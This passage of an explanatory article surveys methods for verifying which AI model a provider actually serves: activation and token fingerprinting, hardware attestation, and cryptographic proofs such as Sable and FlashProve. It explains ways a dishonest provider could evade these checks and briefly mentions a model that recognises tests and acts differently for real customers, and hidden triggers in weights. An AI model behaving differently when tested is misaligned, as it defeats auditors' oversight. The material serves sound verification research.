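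One comparison counts the values that have a different exponent, or scale. Honest runs differed on at most 28 of the 128 values across two types of GPU and three attention kernels. At least 67 differed when the provider had secretly added instructions to the prompt, even if the instruction was only to praise tacos. At least 125 differed when the provider used a different model.

With a limit of 38, the test made no errors in these experiments. But Ong and colleagues chose the limit after looking at the honest runs, so the lack of false alarms among those runs is unsurprising. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect slight retraining or minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

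*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how developers used TOPLOC in practice to check answers that untrusted computers generated for training a model. TOPLOC verified answers up to 100 times faster than those computers could generate them. The computers' owners were rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work, and didn't know in advance which answers the developers would check.

Karvonen and colleagues propose two separate methods in *DiFR*. Activation-DiFR also compares activations, but compresses them differently. The provider and the checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, and multiply the activations by it. This turns thousands of numbers into a handful, such as eight, while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of activations. If $f$ is the provider's compressed result and $\hat{f}$ the checker's, the score for a token is the distance

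$$d = \lVert f - \hat{f} \rVert.$$

Rounding produces a small distance, and changing the model usually produces a larger one. The method needs 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

Comparing activations can't show that the model chose the words. A provider could generate an answer with a small model, then run the finished text through the large one and save the activation fingerprints from that second step. Those fingerprints would match. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves the provider no money, because it still has to run the large model. But they also say that a model often reads text three to five times faster than it generates it, so the provider might still save money.

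Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the tokens themselves. It relies on sampling that adds a pseudorandom number to each logit, as in SGLang's deterministic mode. A checker with the same seed can compute the same numbers, which removes almost all the uncertainty about which token should be sampled. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched the checker's exactly.

When the tokens differ, the checker measures by how much. Let $\hat{t}$ be the token that the checker would pick and $t$ the one that the provider delivered. With logits $\ell$, random numbers $g$ and temperature $T$, the gap is

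$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose the random numbers in the refund example bring the order lookup to 2.60, escalation to 2.59 and refusal to −0.50. The checker would pick the lookup. If the provider's assistant escalated the case, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it refused, the gap is 3.10, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

### False alarms and undetected changes

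Lowering the tolerance catches smaller changes to the model but raises more false alarms about honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues summarise performance across all possible tolerances with AUC, the probability that a sample from the altered model gets a higher score than a sample from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two perfectly.

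The best-known result is for Activation-DiFR, which reached an AUC above 0.999 from only two output tokens when the provider had reduced the model's weights to 4 bits. Token-DiFR needs about 300 tokens. The table shows both methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, and includes a stricter AUC that considers only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms.

| Method and sample size | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: strict AUC | 8-bit KV cache: AUC | 8-bit KV cache: strict AUC |
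|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With only two tokens and a low limit on false alarms, Activation-DiFR performs close to chance at detecting a provider that has compressed only the KV cache. Larger samples solve this, but the result then applies to the whole sample and may not identify a single bad answer. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU, Token-DiFR's standard score failed to detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 on this model, even with 10,000 tokens. It detected the change when the provider and checker used the same set-up.

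A false-alarm rate of 1% can still be too high. Suppose one in 1,000 answers comes from the wrong model, and a check catches 90% of these. Among 100,000 answers, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. A stricter limit might reduce the false alarms to 10 but catch only 50 of the 100 answers from the wrong model. An auditor could use the looser limit to decide what to investigate and the stricter one before accusing a provider.

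Someone also has to decide which differences count as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a standard library from Hugging Face differed from vLLM about as much as vLLM with a compressed KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main set of honest runs. Including it would have made the test tolerate more variation and miss more real changes.

Token-DiFR was tested on five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public in November 2025. With greedy decoding, the checker needs no shared seed. The outputs from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with what those companies advertised. Outputs from the other three differed more, but two of these companies used an older prompt template with older hidden instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a provider's set-up differs from the checker's, but its answers may not be worse.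 A dishonest provider could also pass the check by running the full model only for greedy requests.

### Models with secret weights

All these re-runs require the model's weights, so customers can check open models this way but not most leading commercial ones. Developers can do the re-runs internally or let an auditor with access to the weights do them for customers.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for AI services, found only one method that customers can use on their own to verify a provider. It compares samples of a service's answers with samples from the reference weights. With ten samples per prompt, it typically detected a change 77.4% of the time. If the weights are secret, customers can only compare the service with its own earlier answers. That comparison may show that the model has changed, but not whether it was originally the advertised one.

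Some cryptographic proofs let a provider keep the weights secret without anyone repeating the whole computation. Another option is to trust the hardware.

### Hardware attestation

An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about which software was loaded on it. When a protected program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a secret key. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. The statement must also be fresh, or a provider could reuse one from a machine that no longer runs the same program.

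Attestation doesn't require deterministic inference, because nobody has to repeat the computation. An attested server can sample at random, and its outputs can vary with the load.

The attestation statement covers only what the hardware measured. If a program loads the weights from a separate file after the measurement, the customer learns which program ran but not which model. To avoid this, the program can contain a hash of the correct weights and load only weights that match it. The program also has to sign each answer with a key that never leaves the protected environment. Otherwise, the provider could attest one machine and answer from another. Attestation also doesn't show that the program is free of mistakes.

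Customers must trust the company that designed and made the chip, and how it manages its keys. Song adds that they must also trust the chip's built-in software and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are unsuitable for large-scale use with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Sealed enclosures could help by preventing or recording physical tampering.

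*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines attestation with re-execution for models with secret weights. The provider records the activations that pass between blocks of layers, along with their hashes. The customer picks some blocks and recomputes them inside trusted hardware. This takes less work than repeating the whole run, but it can miss cheating in a block the customer didn't pick.

Attestation may not be enough between rival governments, because one of them could control both the data centre and the people with physical access to it. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests also measuring signals from outside, such as the chips' power use. These measurements reveal less about secret models than other methods, but are less precise. They could help tell broad types of work apart, but would probably not distinguish two similar versions of a model.

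### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

An auditor can link a safety test to a public service by recording the model's commitment during the test and requiring the company to use the same commitment for the service. The auditor then checks the service against that commitment, either by re-running a random sample of real requests or by checking attestations from the servers. Because the developer may not want to share the model or the auditor to reveal the test questions, *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions work by OpenMined on audits that keep both secret.

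The commitment has to cover everything that affected the test result. Suppose the auditor tested the refund assistant with a hidden instruction to ask a human about refunds of 50 dollars or more. If the company removes the instruction after the test, the assistant may start approving these refunds without asking, even though its weights are the same. The commitment also has to cover the assistant's tools and any separate filter that blocked harmful answers during the test.

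Even with a complete commitment, matching re-runs wouldn't reveal that a model recognises tests and behaves differently for real customers. The auditor would have to read the answers to notice the difference.

Updates also cause a problem, because fixing a typo in the hidden instructions changes the commitment just as a complete retraining does, and the new hash doesn't show how large the change was. Requiring a full safety test after every change would delay even trivial corrections, but a company that decided alone which changes were trivial could avoid a new test by describing a major change as minor. An auditor with access to both versions could compare them and decide how much to retest.

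## What does a cryptographic proof of inference add?

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a customer check that an answer came from the model the provider committed to. The customer doesn't have to see the weights, re-run the model or trust the provider's hardware. The check relies on mathematics and on hash functions that nobody knows how to break. But a proof takes far more computing time to produce than the answer. The proofs from the leading systems also apply to an integer version of the model, which often picks different words from the original.

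### The statement and its proof

Sable is a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement that a provider has to prove as

$$y = F(W, x, r).$$

Here $W$ is the set of weights the provider has committed to, $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the seed for random sampling and $y$ is the output. $F$ is the complete procedure that computes $y$ from $W$, $x$ and $r$, including every multiplication, rounding step and choice of token. The customer knows $x$ and $y$ and has the commitment to $W$, but doesn't need $W$ itself.

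As with re-runs, the provider must not be able to choose the seed. In Sable, the customer sends a random number with the request, and the seed is a hash of this number, the prompt, the commitment and the decoding settings. A provider could still refuse requests until a customer's new number gave a seed it liked, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

The provider could hand over every intermediate number, but checking them all would take about as long as running the model. Proof systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that their sum is 17. It treats them as values of a function $g(a,b)$, with $g(0,0)=3$, $g(0,1)=5$, $g(1,0)=2$ and $g(1,1)=7$. For other values of $a$ and $b$, the function follows a straight line whenever only one of the two changes. The check then has four steps:

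1. The provider sends the line $8 + a$, which is $g(a,0)+g(a,1)$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 9, which add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a random value for $a$, say 10. The line gives 18.
3. The provider sends the line $-7 + 32b$, which is $g(10,b)$. Its values at 0 and 1 are −7 and 25, which add up to 18.
4. The checker picks a random value for $b$, say 4. The line gives 121, so the checker only has to confirm from the commitment that $g(10,4)=121$.

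A provider that claimed a sum of 20 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line gives a wrong value for all but at most one choice of $a$. The provider then has to support that wrong value with another false line, and the last step will almost certainly expose it. Sable draws these values at random from about $2^{124}$ numbers. Each extra round doubles how many numbers the sum can include, so 30 rounds can cover over a billion. The method suits language models well because matrix multiplication consists of long sums.

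In the last step, the provider must open the commitment at a single point. It first encodes the committed numbers with an error-correcting code, which doubles the data's length and ensures that the encodings of any two different sets of data differ in more than half of their positions. Then it publishes hashes of the encoded data and reveals 153 randomly chosen groups of values, many of which would show any tampering.

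No checker has to be present while the provider does this, and anyone can check the finished proof later, because a hash of the proof so far determines each random choice. If the provider alters the proof to get easier questions, the hash changes and so do the questions. Solberg puts the chance that a single attempt at a false proof succeeds at about $2^{-103}$, under the usual assumption that the hash function behaves like a random one.

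### What zero-knowledge hides

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains. A company with secret weights can therefore let customers verify an answer without revealing more about the weights than the answer itself does. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists this among four properties that Anthropic wanted for its system, FlashProve. The others are that honest proofs pass, that nobody can forge a proof, and that checking takes little work compared with the original computation.

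Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a few of the weights. Sable divides each column of encoded weights into about 4.2 million groups, and every proof reveals 153 of them at random. After $T$ proofs, someone who kept them all would have, on average, a fraction

$$1 - e^{-153T/4{,}194{,}304}$$

of the groups. Because the code doubles the data, half of the groups are enough to calculate the rest. Setting the fraction to one half gives $T \approx 19{,}000$, so a busy service could give away its entire model in a day. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. Its proofs are still useful there, since a customer can check an answer without owning a GPU large enough to run the model.

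### Why the model has to use integers

The equation $y = F(W, x, r)$ makes sense only if the same $W$, $x$ and $r$ always give the same $y$. Ordinary floating-point inference doesn't meet this condition. Batch-invariant kernels can fix this, but the proof would still have to reproduce every floating-point rounding. Integer sums involve no rounding, and the developer can define the few remaining rounding steps exactly.

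Each of these steps becomes a condition that only one answer satisfies. Suppose the model has to divide an integer $s$ by $2^k$ and round to the nearest whole number $c$. The provider proves that

$$0 \le s + 2^{k-1} - 2^k c < 2^k.$$

For $s = 789$ and $k = 3$, the correct answer is 99, and the middle expression is $789 + 4 - 792 = 1$, which lies between 0 and 8. An answer of 98 would give 9, and 100 would give −7, so both would fail. For functions such as exponentials, the developer publishes a table of whole-number values, and the provider proves that it used the right entry.

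Proof systems also do arithmetic modulo a prime number, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the prime 13, for example, $8 \times 5 = 1$, because 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. A dishonest provider could use such coincidences to pass off a wrong result. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg limits the size of every number in the model so that no condition can hold only because of wrapping.

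These limits make $F$ undefined if an unusual prompt pushes an intermediate number out of range, and the provider then can't produce a proof. This didn't happen in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences designed to provoke it. But somebody who knows the weights could search for such a prompt more cleverly, and a provider could use the undefined cases as an excuse to refuse a request.

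### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Anthropic's security research team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. A third party had compressed the weights they used to 4 bits. Unlike Sable, FlashProve is zero-knowledge. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture.

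Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it without a GPU takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one. The provider has to repeat the commitment after about 16 million requests because the masking that hides the weights supports only a limited number of proofs.

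Most of the 110 tokens per second are tokens that the model reads, not tokens that it writes. Solberg explains that the prover handles a batch of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, in 223 seconds, and that by default each proof checks only the one token that follows the request. A customer would therefore wait almost four minutes for the proof of a single token, although other customers could get theirs from the same batch. The prover can also check every token of a finished reply, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that this made no measurable difference to the speed.

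FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Both figures compare it with vLLM processing prompts, which is faster per token than generating text, so the factor would probably be lower for a long reply. FlashProve is still much faster than VerInf, an earlier system that Anthropic says took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. At its average rate, FlashProve would take about nine seconds. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but it hasn't published its code.

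FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most real conversations. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models and does not check random sampling. Anthropic describes it as a research prototype, and Ticong found no announced plans to use it in commercial Claude services.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol has three properties: completeness (honest proofs pass), soundness (false proofs fail except with a tiny probability), and zero-knowledge (the proofs reveal nothing about the weights). The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

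Most users would run a faster C++ verifier, which has no such guarantee. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but it could still have a bug that makes it accept a forged proof nobody had tried. A customer with a lot at stake could run the Lean version as a second check.

The prover, the program that produces the proofs, has no formal guarantee either. A mistake in it can't make a customer's verifier accept a false statement if the verifier is correct, but it could produce proofs that fail or that leak the secret weights. Anthropic also warns that the time the prover takes might reveal something about the weights, and this version doesn't prevent that.

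A more basic risk is that the Lean theorems describe a slightly different system from the one people run. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code. Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise the three match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

### Sable: proofs of whole replies

A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including random sampling at a positive temperature. The prover runs the model once over the prompt and the finished reply together, which is faster than generating the reply again one token at a time. It then proves that each token is the one the model would have chosen at that point.

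The proof also covers the rule for when the model stops writing. Suppose the refund assistant writes "Your refund is approved if you return the item". If the proof left out the stopping rule, as FlashProve's does, a company could deliver only "Your refund is approved" and the proof would still pass, because the model did write those words in that order.

Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, using one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds to generate and cost about 6.4 cents in rented GPU time. A proof for 16,384 tokens took just under seven minutes. The 4,096-token proof was about 135 MiB and took 19 seconds to check on one CPU core. An auditor could easily handle a few proofs like this, but sending one with every chatbot message would be impractical.

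Solberg also reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. In these tests, all but 16 of the tokens belonged to the prompt, and a model processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates reply tokens. If 512 of the 4,096 tokens were in the reply, answering a single user would take about 20 seconds, and the proof would take only about 4.5 times as long as that. The factor would rise again on a busy server that generates many replies at once. Any such factor is therefore hard to interpret without the reply length and the server load.

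The customer has to see the full text that the model received, including any instructions that the provider added to the prompt. If the provider adds instructions that the customer hasn't seen, the proof covers a different prompt, and the customer's verifier will reject it. This protects customers from secret instructions, but it would deter companies that regard their instructions as trade secrets.

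Sable's protocol has no machine-checked security proof. Solberg proved its security on paper and tested the verifier on small models by corrupting each message of a proof in turn, changing the weights, and forging samples. The verifier rejected all of these attempts, but the tests covered only attacks that Solberg thought of.

### The gap between the original model and the proved one

The integer model and the original use different arithmetic, so they don't always produce the same words. Solberg measured the difference on Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with the differences caused by two ordinary ways of compressing the model to 8 bits. "Same next token" is the share of positions in a set of encyclopedia articles at which greedy decoding produces the same token as it does with the original model. MMLU and GSM8K are the tests of knowledge and school mathematics from earlier sections.

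| Version of the model | Same next token as the original | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating-point | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integers for matrix multiplication | 93.9% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable's version picks a different token at more than one position in eight, yet its test scores are only slightly lower. Many of the changed tokens are presumably near-ties, where either token would do. Solberg traced about a third of the rise in perplexity to rounding in the attention step, and the cause of the rest is still unknown. Using more precise numbers in that step would make a proof of 4,096 tokens take an estimated 30% longer, and one of 16,384 tokens 68% longer.

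Models with similar scores can also behave differently. The integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 92.2% on GSM8K and the original scored 93.9%, but the integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers (40%) in a step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."), compared with 92 (7%) for the original. One of the ordinary 8-bit versions did so 324 times, so the change in style is not unique to integer models.

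None of these tests measures safety, and an auditor's findings about the original model don't automatically apply to the integer version. The two may well behave alike on most requests, but a refusal can depend on a close choice between two tokens, and nobody has tested whether the integer version makes the same choice. The auditor has to repeat the safety tests on the integer version, because that is the one the company's proof covers.

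The company also has to serve the integer model to everyone. If it kept the original for ordinary customers and ran the integer model only when somebody asked for a proof, the proofs would not cover most answers. Solberg wrote a server for Sable's integer model to show that general use is feasible. For a single user, it generates text slightly faster than a server running the 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 users at once, it generates text at 79% of that server's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

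An honest company that serves the floating-point model can't simply add proofs afterwards. Anthropic's team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with FlashProve's integer model. Ticong reports that every reply contained at least one token that was not the integer model's first choice. The team scored these replies without running the full cryptographic check, but all 192 would have failed under a strict greedy rule, even though nobody had swapped the model.

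This result is unsurprising. Solberg cites Anthropic's finding that the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token of a 100-token reply had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the whole reply would match with a probability of

$$0.932^{100} \approx 0.0009,$$

or less than one in a thousand. The true chance may be higher, because a model is often surer of its own text than of an encyclopedia article.

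FlashProve's looser policy accepts tokens other than the integer model's top-ranked token, within set limits. Honest floating-point replies can then pass, but so might text from another source, such as a smaller model whose tokens the large model also assigns high probability. Ticong points out that a pass under this policy doesn't establish how the text was produced.

Customers also need to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. A provider that supplies the commitment itself could commit to a cheap model, give it the name of an expensive one and still supply valid proofs. With Sable, customers also need an independent copy of the hash of the lookup tables, because a provider that chose the tables could change the computation without changing the weights. Anyone can recompute both values from an open model's published files, but customers of a secret model have to rely on somebody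 who has seen it, such as the auditor who tested it.

### FlashProve-Next: checking the original arithmetic

FlashProve-Next is a preprint by Song, an independent researcher, who objects that companies do not run integer models, so an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove a genuine answer. These failures can also leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden numbers inside the model. Song therefore keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves that its results are correct within a tolerance.

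The server answers with its usual random sampling and shortcuts, and records intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program commits to this record and picks parts of the computation at random. For each part, it proves that the recorded output is close enough to what the committed weights would give for the recorded inputs. Each check starts from recorded numbers, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer and the tolerance can stay small. The proof is designed not to reveal the weights, the hidden instructions or the model's private reasoning.

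Random checks can't guarantee that every part is right. If half of the computation is wrong, a dishonest provider passes all 105 checks with probability $2^{-105}$. It can alter its record and try again to get a different selection, but even $2^{64}$ attempts would give it a chance of about $2^{-41}$.

The guarantee applies only at or above that threshold. By default, it does not cover a provider that skips just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the tokens, and Song states that such a reply could still be accepted. The 105 random checks would usually catch that much cheating, but Song does not guarantee it. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

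Small changes are a more serious problem. If a provider replaces one token in a 100-token reply, 105 random checks of the tokens miss it about 35% of the time, so the provider would need about three attempts on average to avoid detection. Changing one token may be enough to turn an approved refund into a refused one. Song explicitly excludes such tampering and concentrates on providers that want to save money, for example by using a smaller model, which makes every part of the computation wrong. FlashProve-Next is therefore much better suited to catching a provider that cuts costs than one that wants to change a particular answer.

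The guarantee also doesn't cover some ways of saving money. Song describes a trick in which the provider sets the model's internal values for the earlier text to zero after the first few layers. In an 80-layer model, this could skip 92% of the computation for that text while each sampled part still looked consistent. Song considers the trick too unusual to defend against and has not measured how much it harms the answers.

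The evidence for the system is still thin. In a test on five models, Song found no false alarms among 1.85 million blocks of matrix computation. If these blocks were a random sample, the true rate could still be about 1.6 per million. At that rate, an honest reply with 100 sampled blocks would fail about once in 6,000 times, while Song's target is once in a million. To meet that target, Song relies on an argument that honest results always stay within the tolerance if the GPU's kernels obey certain rounding limits. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, took about 450 seconds of GPU time in a weaker setting where an outside source supplies the random choices. For larger models, Song reports only partial proofs or reduced settings.

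### A proved answer can still be wrong

All of these proofs show where an answer came from, not whether it is true. A proof can be valid, just as a re-run can match, even when the prompt contains false data or the model invents a court case, because the output still agrees exactly with $F$.

Infobae mentions that a company could prove that a particular AI system had approved its business plan, and that a developer could prove that an advanced security model had reviewed some code. The first proof would be evidence that the model had approved the plan, but not that the plan was good. The company might also have rewritten the plan many times and kept the only version that the model approved. The developer's proof would show that the model had reported no faults in the code it received, so its usefulness depends on how well that model finds faults.

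A valid proof doesn't make the model safe either, since any hidden trigger would be part of $W$. It also doesn't reveal what else the provider's machines are doing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, developers and governments may want credible evidence that their rivals have limited high-risk AI development. Proofs of inference could show that particular answers came from an approved model, but a data centre could produce all of those proofs while training a forbidden model on other machines.
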